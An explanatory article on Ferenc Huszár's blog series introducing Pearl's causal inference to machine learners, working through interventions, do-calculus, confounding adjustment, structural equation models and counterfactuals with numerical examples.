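# Ferenc Huszár's blog series on causal inference for machine learners

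## What are the posts, and what prompted them?

Ferenc Huszár published four tutorial posts about causal inference on his blog, inFERENCe, between May 2018 and June 2021. Causal inference is the study of how to work out what an action would do, or what caused an outcome, often from data that didn't come from an experiment. The posts explain the approach that Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed over several decades. Huszár wrote them for people who build machine learning systems, who tend to know probability well but have mostly used it for prediction.

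Huszár was one of those people. In 2018 he was a senior machine learning researcher at Twitter, which had bought Magic Pony Technology, the start-up where he worked, in 2016. He joined the University of Cambridge in 2020 and is now Professor of Machine Learning there. He also founded Reasonable, a company working on language models that write programs, and expects to take a long leave from his professorship for it.

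On the blog's "about" page, Huszár writes that he returned to research in 2015 after three years as a data scientist and found he had "basically slept through the deep learning revolution". He started the blog to catch up, and writing about the papers he had missed helped him understand them. He wrote the causal inference posts out of the same habit, and he says openly in them when he has only just understood something.

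### Pearl's book and the interview

Pearl won the 2011 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, largely for Bayesian networks, a method from the 1980s that made it practical for a program to reason from uncertain evidence. For example, given a patient who has come back from Africa with a fever and body aches, the program can work out that malaria is the most likely explanation. Pearl then moved on to cause and effect. In May 2018 he and Dana Mackenzie published *The Book of Why*, his first book for a general audience, according to UCLA Samueli's *Artificial intelligence pioneer’s new book examines the science of cause and effect* (2018). The statistician Andrew Gelman described it in his review, *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), as three books in one: an exposition of Pearl's method, a history of that method and its rivals, and worked cases such as smoking and cancer.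 Gelman also admitted that he had trouble seeing the point of Pearl's writing on causal inference, so Huszár's years of indifference were not unusual.

The interview with Pearl that prompted Huszár's series, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, appeared in Quanta Magazine on 15 May 2018. Pearl began by complaining that algebra is symmetric. An equation that links air pressure to a barometer's reading works equally well in both directions, so it doesn't show that the storm makes the barometer fall and not the other way around. Pearl said that science had lacked a notation for this asymmetry and that he had supplied one.

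Pearl's complaint about artificial intelligence followed from this. Machine learning, as he saw it, worked entirely in "diagnostic mode". A program labels a picture as a cat or a tiger, or predicts how something will develop, without considering what would happen if somebody intervened. Pearl saw deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on large amounts of data, as the same exercise on a larger scale, and he said its impressive achievements amounted to "just curve fitting". A machine would need a causal model to reason about interventions or its own past, and he called this "a mathematical fact, not opinion".

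The remark sounds harsher when quoted alone than it does in context. When asked whether machine learning had failed to impress him, Pearl said he was very impressed, because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems. He was asking what should come next. He wanted a robot scientist that could plan an experiment, and machines that could talk with people about what they should have done differently. He guessed that in about ten years people would be programming models of reality into machines, and that machines would later propose such models themselves and check them against evidence.

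The argument here combines a mathematical claim with a description of a research field. The mathematical claim is that data on which things occur together are not enough, on their own, to determine what an action would do. This can be proved, and Huszár's second post demonstrates it with a few lines of code. The description of the field is that deep learning, as of 2018, was stuck at the level of associations. That could be wrong or become outdated without affecting the mathematics.

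Three days after the interview, Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) took the second claim further in the *Wall Street Journal*, writing that the machine learning programs of the day could not tell whether a crowing rooster makes the sun rise or the reverse. Machine learning researchers noticed the curve-fitting remark. *Controversy*, a thread on the forum of the teaching organisation fast.ai, described it as a very controversial accusation and reported that Yann LeCun, a founder of deep learning, had replied to it in an interview with Bloomberg.

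### Huszár's change of mind

Huszár replied within days. He opens *ML beyond Curve Fitting* (2018) with the book and the interview, which people in his circle had been sharing widely, and calls Pearl's verdict an overstatement. He adds that productive debates often start from controversial or outright arrogant comments, and compares Pearl's comment to an earlier charge that machine learning was alchemy.

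His counterexample, given in a parenthesis, is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and collecting rewards, as when it plays a game against itself many thousands of times. Because the program picks its own moves, its data already include the results of different actions. This is a fair objection to the phrase "diagnostic mode", and Quanta's own introduction had listed computers that master ancient games among the field's successes. But trial and error requires a setting where mistakes are acceptable, and nobody can let a program experiment on people to learn which habits cause cancer. Huszár seems to accept this limit. In the post's summary he writes only that being able to control some variables may allow a reinforcement learner to sidestep causal questions.

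In the rest of his introduction, Huszár says he first met do-calculus, Pearl's set of rules for working out the effects of interventions, in what he describes as an advanced and very unpopular undergraduate course on Bayesian networks. He came across it again every two or three years, thought each time that it was "difficult and/or impractical", and moved on. This time he became "a full-on believer". He now thought the basics were close to elementary hygiene for anybody who works with data and conditional probabilities, and was embarrassed to have ignored them for his whole career.

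### The four posts

Only the first post is from 2018, though people often date the whole series to that year. More than two years passed between the third post and the fourth.

- **Part 1, May 2018.** *ML beyond Curve Fitting* introduces the difference between observing a variable and setting it, and outlines what do-calculus is for. It must have appeared between 15 May, when Quanta ran the interview, and 26 May, when a blog post headed *Addressing Causation vs Curve Fitting* (2018) reprinted its opening paragraphs.
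- **Part 2, January 2019.** *Illustrating Interventions via a Toy Example* presents three short programs whose output looks identical until somebody fixes one of the variables. Huszár wrote it the week after lecturing at the Machine Learning Summer School in Stellenbosch, South Africa, which ran from 7 to 18 January 2019 according to the organisers' own list, MLSS's *Machine Learning Summer Schools*. He told his readers that he was a newcomer to causal inference and had chosen the topic for exactly that reason.
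- **Part 3, early 2019.** *Causal Inference 3* grew out of the same lecture. Huszár had meant to leave out counterfactuals, questions about what would have happened otherwise, because he was not sure he understood them. Then David Blei, a fellow speaker on a panel about causality, remarked on how hard they are to explain. Huszár had five slides finished at that point and took the remark as a challenge. One of the results in the post, a link between counterfactuals and interventions, he owed to a student's question.
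- **Part 4, 10 June 2021.** Huszár wrote the last post with his PhD student Patrik Reizinger. It sets out how causal models relate to ordinary statistical ones. Readers had been waiting for it: the notes in *Intro to causal inference by Ferenc* (2021), from March of that year, mention a promised fourth part that had yet to appear. Huszár was by then at Cambridge, where causal inference was a topic on his graduate module in 2021 and 2022.

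### The vocabulary the posts assume

Huszár takes four ideas for granted that a reader from outside the field will need.

A **joint distribution** gives the probability of every combination of values that a set of variables can take. Suppose a commuter records whether it rained and whether the train was late on 100 mornings. It rained and the train was late on 15 mornings, it rained and the train was on time on 15, it was dry and the train was late on 7, and it was dry and the train was on time on 63. Treated as probabilities, the proportions 0.15, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.63 are the joint distribution of rain and lateness. Adding variables adds combinations. Stanford's *Intro Causality* describes hospital patients by treatment, outcome and kidney stone size, which gives eight combinations because each variable has two possible values.

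A **conditional distribution** describes one variable in only those cases where another has a known value. Of the diary's 30 rainy mornings, 15 had a late train, so the probability of lateness given rain is 0.15 divided by 0.30, or 50%. On dry mornings it is 7 out of 70, or 10%. In symbols, writing x for the weather and y for the train, p(y|x) = p(x,y)/p(x). The calculation also works in the other direction. Of the 22 late trains, 15 came on rainy mornings, so the probability of rain given a late train is about 68%. Late trains don't cause rain, but the four numbers don't show this, which is the same problem Pearl raised with his barometer example.

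**Supervised learning** trains a program on examples labelled with the right answer, so that it can predict the answer for new cases. An estate agent who plots the floor areas of a few hundred flats against their sale prices, then draws a smooth line through the points to estimate the price of the next flat, is literally curve fitting. A deep network does something similar with far more inputs and a curve with millions of adjustable numbers. It usually learns a conditional distribution, or a summary of one, such as the likely price given the flat or the likely label given the picture.

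A **causal diagram** represents causal information that the joint distribution leaves out. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A missing arrow is an assumption that there is no direct influence. Huszár and Reizinger (2021), in *Causal Diagrams, Markov Factorization, Structural Equation Models*, give altitude and temperature as an example. A lost hiker could use a thermometer to help estimate her altitude, or an altimeter to help estimate the temperature, so each variable predicts the other. But the arrow goes only from altitude to temperature, because moving a town up a mountain would cool it, while heating the town would not raise its altitude. In general, data alone cannot determine which diagram is right, so someone has to supply it from knowledge of how the world works.

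### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions into three kinds, and the series follows his order. *The Book of Why* and O'Reilly Radar's *What is causal inference?* (2022) both call this arrangement the "ladder of causation". The tutorial *An introduction to Causal inference* pairs each level with a verb.

Seeing covers questions of association. For example, a doctor who sees a fever and asks how likely malaria is needs only a conditional distribution estimated from past patients. Doing covers interventions. Pearl's example in the interview is "What if we ban cigarettes?" Records of who smokes and who falls ill can't answer this alone, because smokers may differ from other people in many other ways. Answering it requires an experiment, or those records together with a causal diagram. Imagining covers counterfactuals, such as "What if I had finished high school?" The person asking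 did not finish, and no experiment can show how their life would have gone if they had.

Interventional and counterfactual questions are easy to confuse. Quanta's introduction to the interview describes counterfactual questions as asking how things would change under some intervention, although Pearl distinguishes the two in his answers. Huszár warns in *Causal Inference 3* that many researchers apply "counterfactual" to almost any technique related to causality, and says he will keep to Pearl's narrow sense. The distinction matters because the two kinds of question can have very different answers. For example, a policy may have little effect on average but still have been decisive for one person.

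Parts 1 and 2 of the series cover doing, which Pearl writes with the do operator. Part 3 covers imagining, for which Huszár needs a more detailed model. This is the structural equation model, which specifies how each variable is computed from its causes. Part 4 returns to seeing, doing and imagining, and matches each with the least detailed model that can support it.

### The thesis

In *ML beyond Curve Fitting*, Huszár proposes that researchers use causal inference to decide what to estimate, and deep learning as one of the tools for estimating it. He rejects the choice between deep learning and causal reasoning that Pearl's interview encourages readers to make.

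For example, a shop could use both causal inference and machine learning to estimate how a price cut would affect its ice cream sales. Its records show high prices alongside high sales, because the owner charges more in hot weather. A network trained to predict sales from price would learn that pattern, but it would be useless for setting prices. The causal step is to draw the diagram, notice that heat affects both price and sales, and conclude that the shop should compare days of similar temperature. Predicting sales from price and temperature together is then an ordinary learning problem, and a deep network may do it very well. The owner could forecast sales without temperature, but needs it to estimate the effect of a price cut. Huszár makes the same point about the third variable in his own diagrams.

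Huszár writes that the ordinary conditional distribution is the right target for classifying images, transcribing speech or translating text. Causal questions arise when somebody will use the estimate to choose an action. His examples are medical treatment, control systems and online recommendations. He had worked on both kinds of problem, on sharpening low-resolution images at Magic Pony and on recommender systems at Twitter.

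Huszár's aim in the first post is much more modest than Pearl's. Pearl told Quanta that robots would one day have free will, and that the first sign might be a team of football-playing robots telling each other "You should have done better." Huszár says almost nothing about the nature of intelligence and argues about which quantity a working researcher should estimate. He also reads Pearl more generously than the transcript warrants. He credits the interview with the claim that deep learning applied to causal inference was under-explored, but Pearl doesn't say that in it. Pearl says that people intoxicated by the success of deep learning don't understand what he is talking about and want to go on fitting curves. The idea of combining deep learning with causal inference seems to come from Huszár's own reading of the dispute.

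## How does setting a variable differ from observing it?

Huszár explains the difference using his espresso machine as an example. The pressure in its boiler ranges from 0 to about 1.1 bar, depending on how long the machine has been on, and a built-in gauge shows it. If he sees the needle at 0.9, the pressure is probably close to 0.9 bar. If he pushes the needle to 0.9 with his finger, the pressure doesn't change.

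In the espresso machine example, x is the gauge reading and y is the boiler pressure. The **observational conditional**, p(y|x), is the distribution that supervised learning usually estimates from recorded data. Here it has a single peak near the reading, with some spread because the gauge is imprecise. The **interventional conditional**, p(y|do(x)), is the distribution y would have if somebody set x to a given value from outside and let everything else run as usual. The do operator is Pearl's notation. Moving the needle doesn't affect the boiler, so p(y|do(x)) equals p(y), the distribution of pressure at a random moment, for every x.

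Huszár writes in *ML beyond Curve Fitting* that he had not previously realized that p(y|do(x)) is an ordinary conditional distribution, but of a different joint distribution. This joint distribution describes the data he would collect if somebody carried out the intervention. A randomized trial, in which the experimenter picks x, produces such data directly, and supervised learning can then estimate p(y|do(x)) in the usual way. When a trial is impossible or unethical, p(y|do(x)) still exists, and causal inference is used to determine whether it can be worked out from other data.

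Forecasting needs p(y|x), while choosing an action needs p(y|do(x)). *Interventional distributions and graph mutation with the do-operator* (Vincent, 2023) illustrates both with interest rates and inflation. An analyst can look up what inflation did when rates were at 2%. A central bank about to set rates at 2% needs to know how inflation would respond, and the old figures may mislead it because past rates were partly a response to the state of the economy.

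### Three programs with the same output

The espresso example needs no theory because readers already know how a gauge works. In his second post, Huszár replaced this familiar device with three short programs that each produce pairs of numbers, x and y. Every e below is a separate random draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

1. x = e1, then y = x + 1 + √3·e2
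2. y = 1 + 2·e1, then x = (y − 1)/4 + (√3/2)·e2
3. z = e1, then y = z + 1 + √3·e2, then x = z

In script 1, x causes y; in script 2, y causes x; and in script 3, a third variable, z, causes both. The pairs of x and y they produce are still statistically identical, because each script draws them from a two-dimensional normal distribution with the same two means, two variances, and covariance, which measures how much x and y vary together. These five numbers fully determine the distribution.

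In script 1, x has mean 0 and variance 1. y is x plus 1 plus independent noise of variance 3, so its mean is 1 and its variance is 1 + 3 = 4. The covariance is 1 because x and y share only x, which has variance 1. In script 2, y has mean 1 and variance 2² = 4. Substituting y into the second line gives x = e1/2 + (√3/2)·e2, which has mean 0 and variance 1/4 + 3/4 = 1. The covariance is 2 × 1/2 = 1. Script 3 uses z where script 1 uses x, so its means, variances and covariance are the same.

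The observational conditional must therefore also be the same for all the scripts. Because the variables are normal, the mean of y given x = 3 is E[y] + (Cov(x, y) / Var(x)) × (3 − E[x]) = 1 + (1/1) × (3 − 0) = 4. The variance is Var(y) − Cov(x, y)² / Var(x) = 4 − 1²/1 = 3. Someone who collects output from any of the scripts and keeps only the pairs with x close to 3 will find that y averages about 4.

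Suppose someone edits each script so that x is always 3. In the causal diagram, this means deleting every arrow that points into x and keeping the rest, which Huszár calls mutilating the diagram. Script 1 has no arrow into x, so the diagram stays the same and y = 3 + 1 + √3·e2, with mean 4 and variance 3. In script 2, the only arrow runs from y to x. Deleting it leaves y = 1 + 2·e1, with mean 1 and variance 4, whatever value x has. In script 3, deleting the arrow from z to x doesn't affect the arrow from z to y, so y keeps its mean of 1 and variance of 4.

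| Script | Diagram | y on observing x = 3 | Mutilated diagram | y on setting x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → y | mean 4, variance 3 | x → y | mean 4, variance 3 |
| 2 | y → x | mean 4, variance 3 | no arrows | mean 1, variance 4 |
| 3 | x ← z → y | mean 4, variance 3 | z → y | mean 1, variance 4 |

This confirms the mathematical part of Pearl's complaint. The three scripts produce the same joint distribution of x and y but different results in the last column. A network trained on unlimited output from one of the scripts could therefore learn that distribution perfectly and still be unable to predict the last column.

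### What happened when readers reran the scripts

Several readers have rebuilt the example in software for probabilistic models and made instructive mistakes. One used NumPyro, a Python library with separate commands for observing a variable ("condition") and setting it ("do"). With 100,000 draws per script, the "do" command gave means for y of 4.00, 0.99 and 1.00, which agree with the theory.

NumPyro's condition command should have given 4 for all three scripts, but it gave 4.00, 0.99 and 1.00 again. The command fixes only variables that a program draws at random. Scripts 2 and 3 compute x from other variables, so the command had no effect there, and the printed summary shows x still varying around 0. Someone who saw only these numbers might conclude that observing and setting are the same. Later in the notebook, the reader rewrote the scripts so that x was always a random draw, and conditioning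 then worked. But the rewritten scripts no longer shared the same joint distribution, and the means came out as 3.00, 1.50 and 1.51.

In *Causal Inference and Counterfactuals* (2019), Zennaro reran the scripts in PyMC3, another Python library. His interventional results matched Huszár's. His observational curves nearly coincided, but the one for script 2 sat slightly to the right, and he left himself a note to check it. The shift arose because, to condition on x, he rewrote the second line of script 2 as a normal draw with standard deviation 3/4. The standard deviation should be √3/2, or about 0.87, because the noise term (√3/2)·e2 has *variance* 3/4. The smaller noise gives x a variance of 1/4 + 9/16 = 0.8125, which raises the mean of y given x = 3 from 4 to 1 + 3/0.8125, or about 4.69.

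Vincent avoided both problems by conditioning on x, keeping only the samples in a narrow slice around x = 2, and all three scripts agreed. This method leaves few samples to work with. When the NumPyro user tried it between 2.9 and 3.0, only 58, 46 and 40 of the 100,000 draws fell inside. Vincent also makes a small mistake in giving the interventional conditional for script 3 as p(y|z). It should be p(y), because nobody has observed z.

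### Replacing one factor

The fourth post describes the same operation in algebra. The **Markov factorization** writes the joint distribution as a product with one factor per variable. Each factor is that variable's distribution conditional on its direct causes, or parents. Altitude, a, is a cause of temperature, t, so their factorization is p(a,t) = p(a)·p(t|a).

An intervention replaces one factor with a point mass, which puts all the probability on the chosen value, and leaves the others unchanged. Heating every town to 25°C replaces p(t|a), and the altitudes still follow p(a). Moving a town to 2,000 metres replaces p(a), and its temperature then follows p(t|a) at 2,000 metres.

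Probability theory also allows the factorization p(a,t) = p(t)·p(a|t), which works equally well for prediction but gives wrong answers for interventions. Under this factorization, heating the towns to 25°C would replace p(t) and leave p(a|t) unchanged, so the predicted altitudes would shift to those typical of places at 25°C. This is why Huszár and Reizinger call the Markov factorization optional for statistical inference but necessary for causal inference.

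They also suggest that p(t|a) would carry over from one country to another, because it describes a physical mechanism that doesn't depend on how mountainous a country is. But a village at 350 metres in Norway is colder than one at 350 metres in Kenya, so latitude belongs in the diagram too. The principle is sound, but only for a diagram that includes all the relevant causes.

Reizinger worked through a numerical example in a later post on his own blog, *Pearls of Causality #10*. Three binary variables form a chain, x → y → z. The probability that x is 1 is 0.4, and y is 1 with probability 0.5 when x is 1 and 0.2 when x is 0. Observing y = 1 gives evidence about its cause, x, and raises the probability that x is 1 from 0.4 to 0.2/0.32 = 0.625. Setting y to 1 leaves that probability at 0.4. The probability that z is 1 is 0.7 in both cases, because z depends only on y.

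Reizinger also describes adding a switch to the diagram, as an extra parent of x, instead of deleting arrows. When the switch is off, x responds to its usual causes, and when it is on, x takes the chosen value. Setting x is then the same as observing that the switch is on, in a larger model. *Position: Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) similarly defends the general claim that Pearl's tools are useful, but ordinary probabilistic modelling can handle causal inference without them. That seems right, but the modeller still has to decide which factors stay the same when the switch is on, and data collected while the switch is off don't contain that information.

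### The three rules of do-calculus

If the data include every variable in the diagram, the factorization is enough to calculate p(y|do(x)). Usually some variables are missing, and it may not be possible to write p(y|do(x)) in terms of the ones that remain. Do-calculus is a set of rules for determining whether it is possible.

Do-calculus has three rules, though Huszár writes that there are four. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, lists "three inference rules", and Tucci (2013), in *Introduction to Judea Pearl's Do-Calculus*, proves the same three. The error doesn't affect Huszár's explanation, because he never states the rules and refers readers to an introductory paper instead.

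Each rule depends on whether certain paths in a diagram are open. A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Knowing the value of a variable in the middle of a path usually closes the path. For instance, once a hiker knows the temperature, knowing the altitude doesn't help her predict whether her water will freeze. The exception is a collider, a variable that two arrows on the path point to. A collider closes the path unless you know its value or the value of one of its effects. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank are unrelated, but if a car won't start, learning that its tank is full makes a flat battery more likely.

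Let X, Y, Z and W be separate sets of variables, where X and W may be empty.

1. **Ignoring an observation.** p(y|do(x), z, w) = p(y|do(x), w) if X and W close every path between Y and Z in the diagram without the arrows into X.
2. **Exchanging setting for observing.** p(y|do(x), do(z), w) = p(y|do(x), z, w) if X and W close every path between Y and Z in the diagram without the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
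3. **Ignoring an intervention.** p(y|do(x), do(z), w) = p(y|do(x), w) if X and W close every path between Y and Z in the diagram without the arrows into X and the arrows into Z. Any member of Z that is a direct or indirect cause of something in W, once the arrows into X are gone, keeps its incoming arrows.

The last sentence of rule 3 is needed because observing an effect of z gives information about the causes of z only when nobody has set z.

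Each of Huszár's scripts needs only one rule. In script 1, removing the arrow out of x leaves no path between x and y, so rule 2 gives p(y|do(x)) = p(y|x). In scripts 2 and 3, removing the arrow into x leaves no path between them, so rule 3 gives p(y|do(x)) = p(y).

A causal quantity is **identifiable** if it can be computed from observational data once the causal diagram is assumed. Huszár calls a quantity identifiable if the three rules of do-calculus can remove every "do" from it, and non-identifiable if they can't. Pearl instead calls a quantity identifiable if any two models that fit the diagram and agree on the observational data must also agree on the quantity. Huang and Valtorta (2012) prove in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* that these definitions are equivalent, so whenever an effect is identifiable in Pearl's sense, some sequence of the three rules will produce its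 formula.

The theorem covers the case in Huszár's post, where the data give the full joint distribution of the recorded variables. But Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026) show in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* that it fails when the data are an arbitrary collection of partial tables. In their example, three two-variable tables together determine the joint distribution of a fourth pair, but no sequence of the rules can derive it.

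### Treatment and severity

The diagrams in Huszár's first post include a third variable, z, but he gives no numbers for it. Suppose that x is a treatment, y is recovery and z is the severity of the illness. Severity affects both the doctor's decision to treat and the chance of recovery. Of 1,000 patients, half have a severe case. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
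|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 280 (70%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 310 (62%) |

The treatment raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points in both groups, yet treated patients recover less often overall because most of them were severely ill to begin with. The observational conditional probability of recovery is 0.58 with treatment and 0.62 without.

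The interventional conditional takes two of the rules. Probability theory alone allows the first step, which splits the patients by severity:

p(y|do(x)) = Σ p(y|do(x), z)·p(z|do(x)), summed over the values of z.

Rule 2 turns p(y|do(x), z) into p(y|x, z). Without the arrow out of x, the only path from treatment to recovery runs back through severity, and knowing the severity closes it. Rule 3 turns p(z|do(x)) into p(z). Without the arrow into x, the only path from treatment to severity runs through recovery, which is a collider. The result is the adjustment formula:

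p(y|do(x)) = Σ p(y|x, z)·p(z).

If everyone is treated, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.70. If nobody is treated, it gives 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.50. A hospital that relied on the overall rates would drop a treatment that saves one patient in five. The formula requires data on both treated and untreated patients at each level of severity. If doctors treated every severe case, the hospital couldn't calculate the 30% rate for untreated severe cases from its records.

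Splitting the patients is not always right. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, describe a drug that works partly by changing blood pressure, which doctors measure at the end of the study. If z were such a measurement, the arrow would run from x to z, no arrow would point into x, and p(y|do(x)) would equal p(y|x). The same table of 1,000 patients would then show that the treatment lowers the recovery rate from 62% to 58%.

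If z is unrecorded, the effect of the treatment is no longer identifiable. Only the bottom row of the table remains, and it fits both the story above and one in which severity has no influence and the treatment does slight harm. The data still limit how large the effect could be. If everyone had received the treatment, at least the 290 treated patients who recovered would have recovered, and at most those 290 plus all 500 untreated patients, for a recovery rate between 29% and 79%. The same reasoning for no treatment gives 31% to 81%, so the effect could be anything from −52 to +48 percentage points.

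Sometimes we can adjust for another variable instead of the missing one. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell's backdoor criterion allows adjustment for any set of variables that contains no effects of x and blocks every path between x and y that begins with an arrow into x. If doctors choose the treatment using only a triage score, adjusting for the recorded score is enough, even though nobody recorded the severity it was based on.

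### Which parts of a diagram can data test?

Huszár says the calculation gives the same result as a trial would if the diagram includes every relevant variable and every arrow points the right way. Otherwise, the result "may be bogus". He adds that observational data can still be used to test parts of a diagram.

The testable parts of a causal diagram are mostly its missing arrows. In the espresso machine, the time since Huszár switched it on affects the pressure, and the pressure affects the reading. The diagram has no arrow directly from time to the reading, so among moments with the same pressure, the reading should be unrelated to the time. If the reading rose over time at the same pressure, the diagram would be wrong. But passing this test doesn't establish the direction of the arrows, because an absurd chain from reading to pressure to time implies the same independence.

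Colliders are more informative because their two causes are unrelated in general but become related once their common effect is known, a pattern that no chain can produce. Causal discovery methods, which try to infer diagrams from data, look for such patterns.

Huszár says that dependencies are testable in the same way as independencies, which is a little too strong. An arrow means that one variable may influence another, but the influence may not show up in the data. A drug could help directly and do equal harm through a side effect, so it would appear unrelated to recovery even though both effects are real. To reject a diagram because a dependence is missing, we must also assume that influences don't cancel like this.

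In the treatment example, every pair of variables has an arrow between them, so the diagram implies no independencies to test and would fit any table of results. The reversed diagram, with z as an effect of treatment, fits equally well. To tell whether the treatment adds 20 points or subtracts 4, the hospital has to know whether its staff recorded z before or after the treatment.

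## What does a counterfactual add to an intervention?

Huszár has a beard and a PhD. In *Causal Inference 3* he asks how likely he would be to have the PhD if he had never grown the beard. He expects the probability to be close to 1, because he would probably have done the degree anyway.

Neither of the conditionals from his earlier posts gives this answer. The observational conditional, p(PhD | no beard), is the share of PhDs among people who happen to be beardless. It would mislead if some hidden trait made people more likely both to grow a beard and to finish a doctorate. The interventional conditional, p(PhD | do(no beard)), is the share of PhDs there would be if something kept everybody beardless. Huszár expects it to be close to the current share in the population, which he puts at 1–3%, because shaving random people wouldn't give them PhDs. That figure is sensible for a stranger, but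 not for Huszár. For his father, who has a moustache and no PhD, the answer should be close to 0.

A counterfactual is about one case, and answering it uses everything known about that case, including how it turned out. David Blei's example was whether Hillary Clinton would have won the 2016 election if she had visited Michigan three days before the vote. Huszár also asks whether Alice, who didn't get a promotion, would have got it if she were a man, which is a question about fairness.

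In questions like these, Clinton seems to have both gone and not gone to Michigan. Huszár avoids the contradiction by using two sets of variables, with a star on the hypothetical ones. His own question becomes p(PhD* = 1 | beard* = 0, beard = 1, PhD = 1, and his other recorded traits). To calculate it, he needs a model that connects the starred variables to the unstarred ones, and a causal diagram isn't detailed enough for that.

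### Structural equation models

A **structural equation model (SEM)** computes each variable with its own function, which takes the variable's parents in the causal diagram and a noise term as inputs. The noise term stands for everything else that affects the variable. You can recover the diagram from the functions' inputs, and generate data by drawing the noise and evaluating the functions in order. The definition in Sander Beckers's *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) also requires the noise terms to be independent of one another, which guarantees that the Markov factorization holds.

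Huszár's script 1, in which x causes y, is already a SEM, with x = e1 and y = x + 1 + √3·e2. Suppose one run produced x = 0.61 and y = 3.01. What would y have been if x had been 3?

1. **Infer the noise from what happened.** The noise contributed 3.01 − 0.61 − 1 = 1.40 to y.
2. **Replace one equation.** The line for x becomes x = 3.
3. **Run the model again with the same noise.** Now y = 3 + 1 + 1.40 = 5.40.

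In script 1, the interventional conditional for x = 3 is a normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 3. The counterfactual is the single number 5.40, because this run's y was 1.40 above the mean for its x, and the calculation adds the same 1.40 to the mean for x = 3. In scripts 2 and 3, x has no effect on y, so y would still have been 3.01.

The first step is this easy only because script 1 adds its noise to the rest of the equation. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) describes such additive models as an especially simple case, in which the leftover part of an observation can be reused under a different action. Often, several values of the noise fit what happened. For example, a treated patient who recovers may have needed the treatment, or she may have recovered without it. The first step then gives a probability for each possibility, and the answer also consists of probabilities.

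### The parallel twin

Huszár pictures the calculation as two tables, one of the real population and one of a parallel universe where nobody can grow a beard. Each real person has a twin in the second table who received the same noise. The twin differs only in having no beard and in whatever follows from that, so a beardless person's twin is an exact copy. A counterfactual is a prediction about the twin based on what is known about the real person. In Huszár's made-up data, his own twin is married and has a PhD but is slightly weaker than he is.

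This prediction is possible because the twins share the same noise. If they had received fresh noise, we could learn nothing about Huszár's twin from knowing that Huszár has a PhD. Heckerman and Shachter had already copied variables in much the same way in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995), and they pointed out that only the decisions that change and the variables that respond to them need a copy.

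Huszár also shows that the interventional conditional is the average of the counterfactuals over the whole observed population. In script 1, setting x to 3 changes each observed y by 3 − x. Since y averages 1 and x averages 0, the counterfactual values average 1 + 3 − 0 = 4, which is the interventional mean.

We can't recover each person's counterfactual probability from the average. If 2% of people would have PhDs in a beardless world, the counterfactual probability might be near 1 for a few people and near 0 for the rest, as Huszár expects, or it might be 2% for everybody. An experiment that measured only the 2% couldn't distinguish these cases.

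### Which SEM is the right one?

In the fourth post, Huszár and Reizinger order models by level of detail. A joint distribution is enough for prediction, as long as the data-generating process stays the same. A Markov factorization also supports interventions, and a SEM also supports counterfactuals. Each model is compatible with several models at the next level, so choosing among them requires information that the less detailed model doesn't contain. More detailed models are also generally harder to estimate from data.

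As an example of several SEMs fitting one factorization, they point out that multiplying normally distributed noise by −1 leaves its distribution unchanged. In script 1 this would give y = x + 1 − √3·e2. But the counterfactual doesn't change either, because the inferred e2 also switches sign. Its contribution to y is still 1.40, and the answer is still 5.40. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) makes the general point that distinct SEMs can agree on every counterfactual, so a SEM may contain more detail than even counterfactual questions need.

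A small change to their example, which is not in either post, does alter the answer. Suppose the sign flips only when x is greater than 2:

- y = x + 1 + √3·e2 if x is at most 2
- y = x + 1 − √3·e2 if x is greater than 2

For any given x, y still has mean x + 1 and variance 3, so the joint distribution and the result of every intervention on x or y are unchanged. But the run with x = 0.61 and y = 3.01 still has a noise contribution of 1.40, and setting x to 3 now gives y = 3 + 1 − 1.40 = 2.60.

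If x were the dose of a drug, the original SEM would describe each patient as doing consistently better or consistently worse than average at every dose. In the altered SEM, patients who do unusually well on a low dose do unusually badly on a high one. A trial that gives each patient one dose can't distinguish the two SEMs. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) traces such disagreements between models to a hidden mismatch in what counts as "the same latent episode".

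### Can anyone test a counterfactual?

Huszár ends the third post by calling counterfactual judgments "hypothetical, subjective, untestable, unfalsifiable". Nobody can rerun history with one detail changed, so he thinks there can't be a general benchmark for them like the ones used for image recognition. He also notes that people rely on such judgments all the time, and he decides to "ignore the philosophical debate about counterfactuals, and just get on with it". In the fourth post, he claims only that experiments cannot verify *some* counterfactual inferences.

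The debate he set aside began in earnest with *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (Dawid, 2000). Philip Dawid, a statistician, objected that nobody can observe these quantities or check the assumptions behind them, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. The choice between 5.40 and 2.60 is an example of this problem. Dawid argued that counterfactuals are unnecessary for predicting the effects of an action and proposed using Bayesian decision theory instead.

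Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replied using two of Dawid's own questions. Answering "I have a headache. Will it help if I take aspirin?" requires only an intervention, while answering "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" requires a counterfactual. Pearl argued that the second question can also be tested, by following people through a series of headaches. If aspirin cured someone's last headache, it should be more likely than average to help with the next one.

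Pearl's test works only if the noise is a lasting feature of the person, such as their metabolism, and he acknowledges that people's characteristics must stay the same over time. If the noise is partly luck that differs between headaches, the next headache doesn't show what would have happened in the last one. Script 1 draws new noise on every run, so running it again wouldn't distinguish 5.40 from 2.60. Somebody who had saved the random draws could check, which is why counterfactuals about computer programs are easier to test than those about patients.

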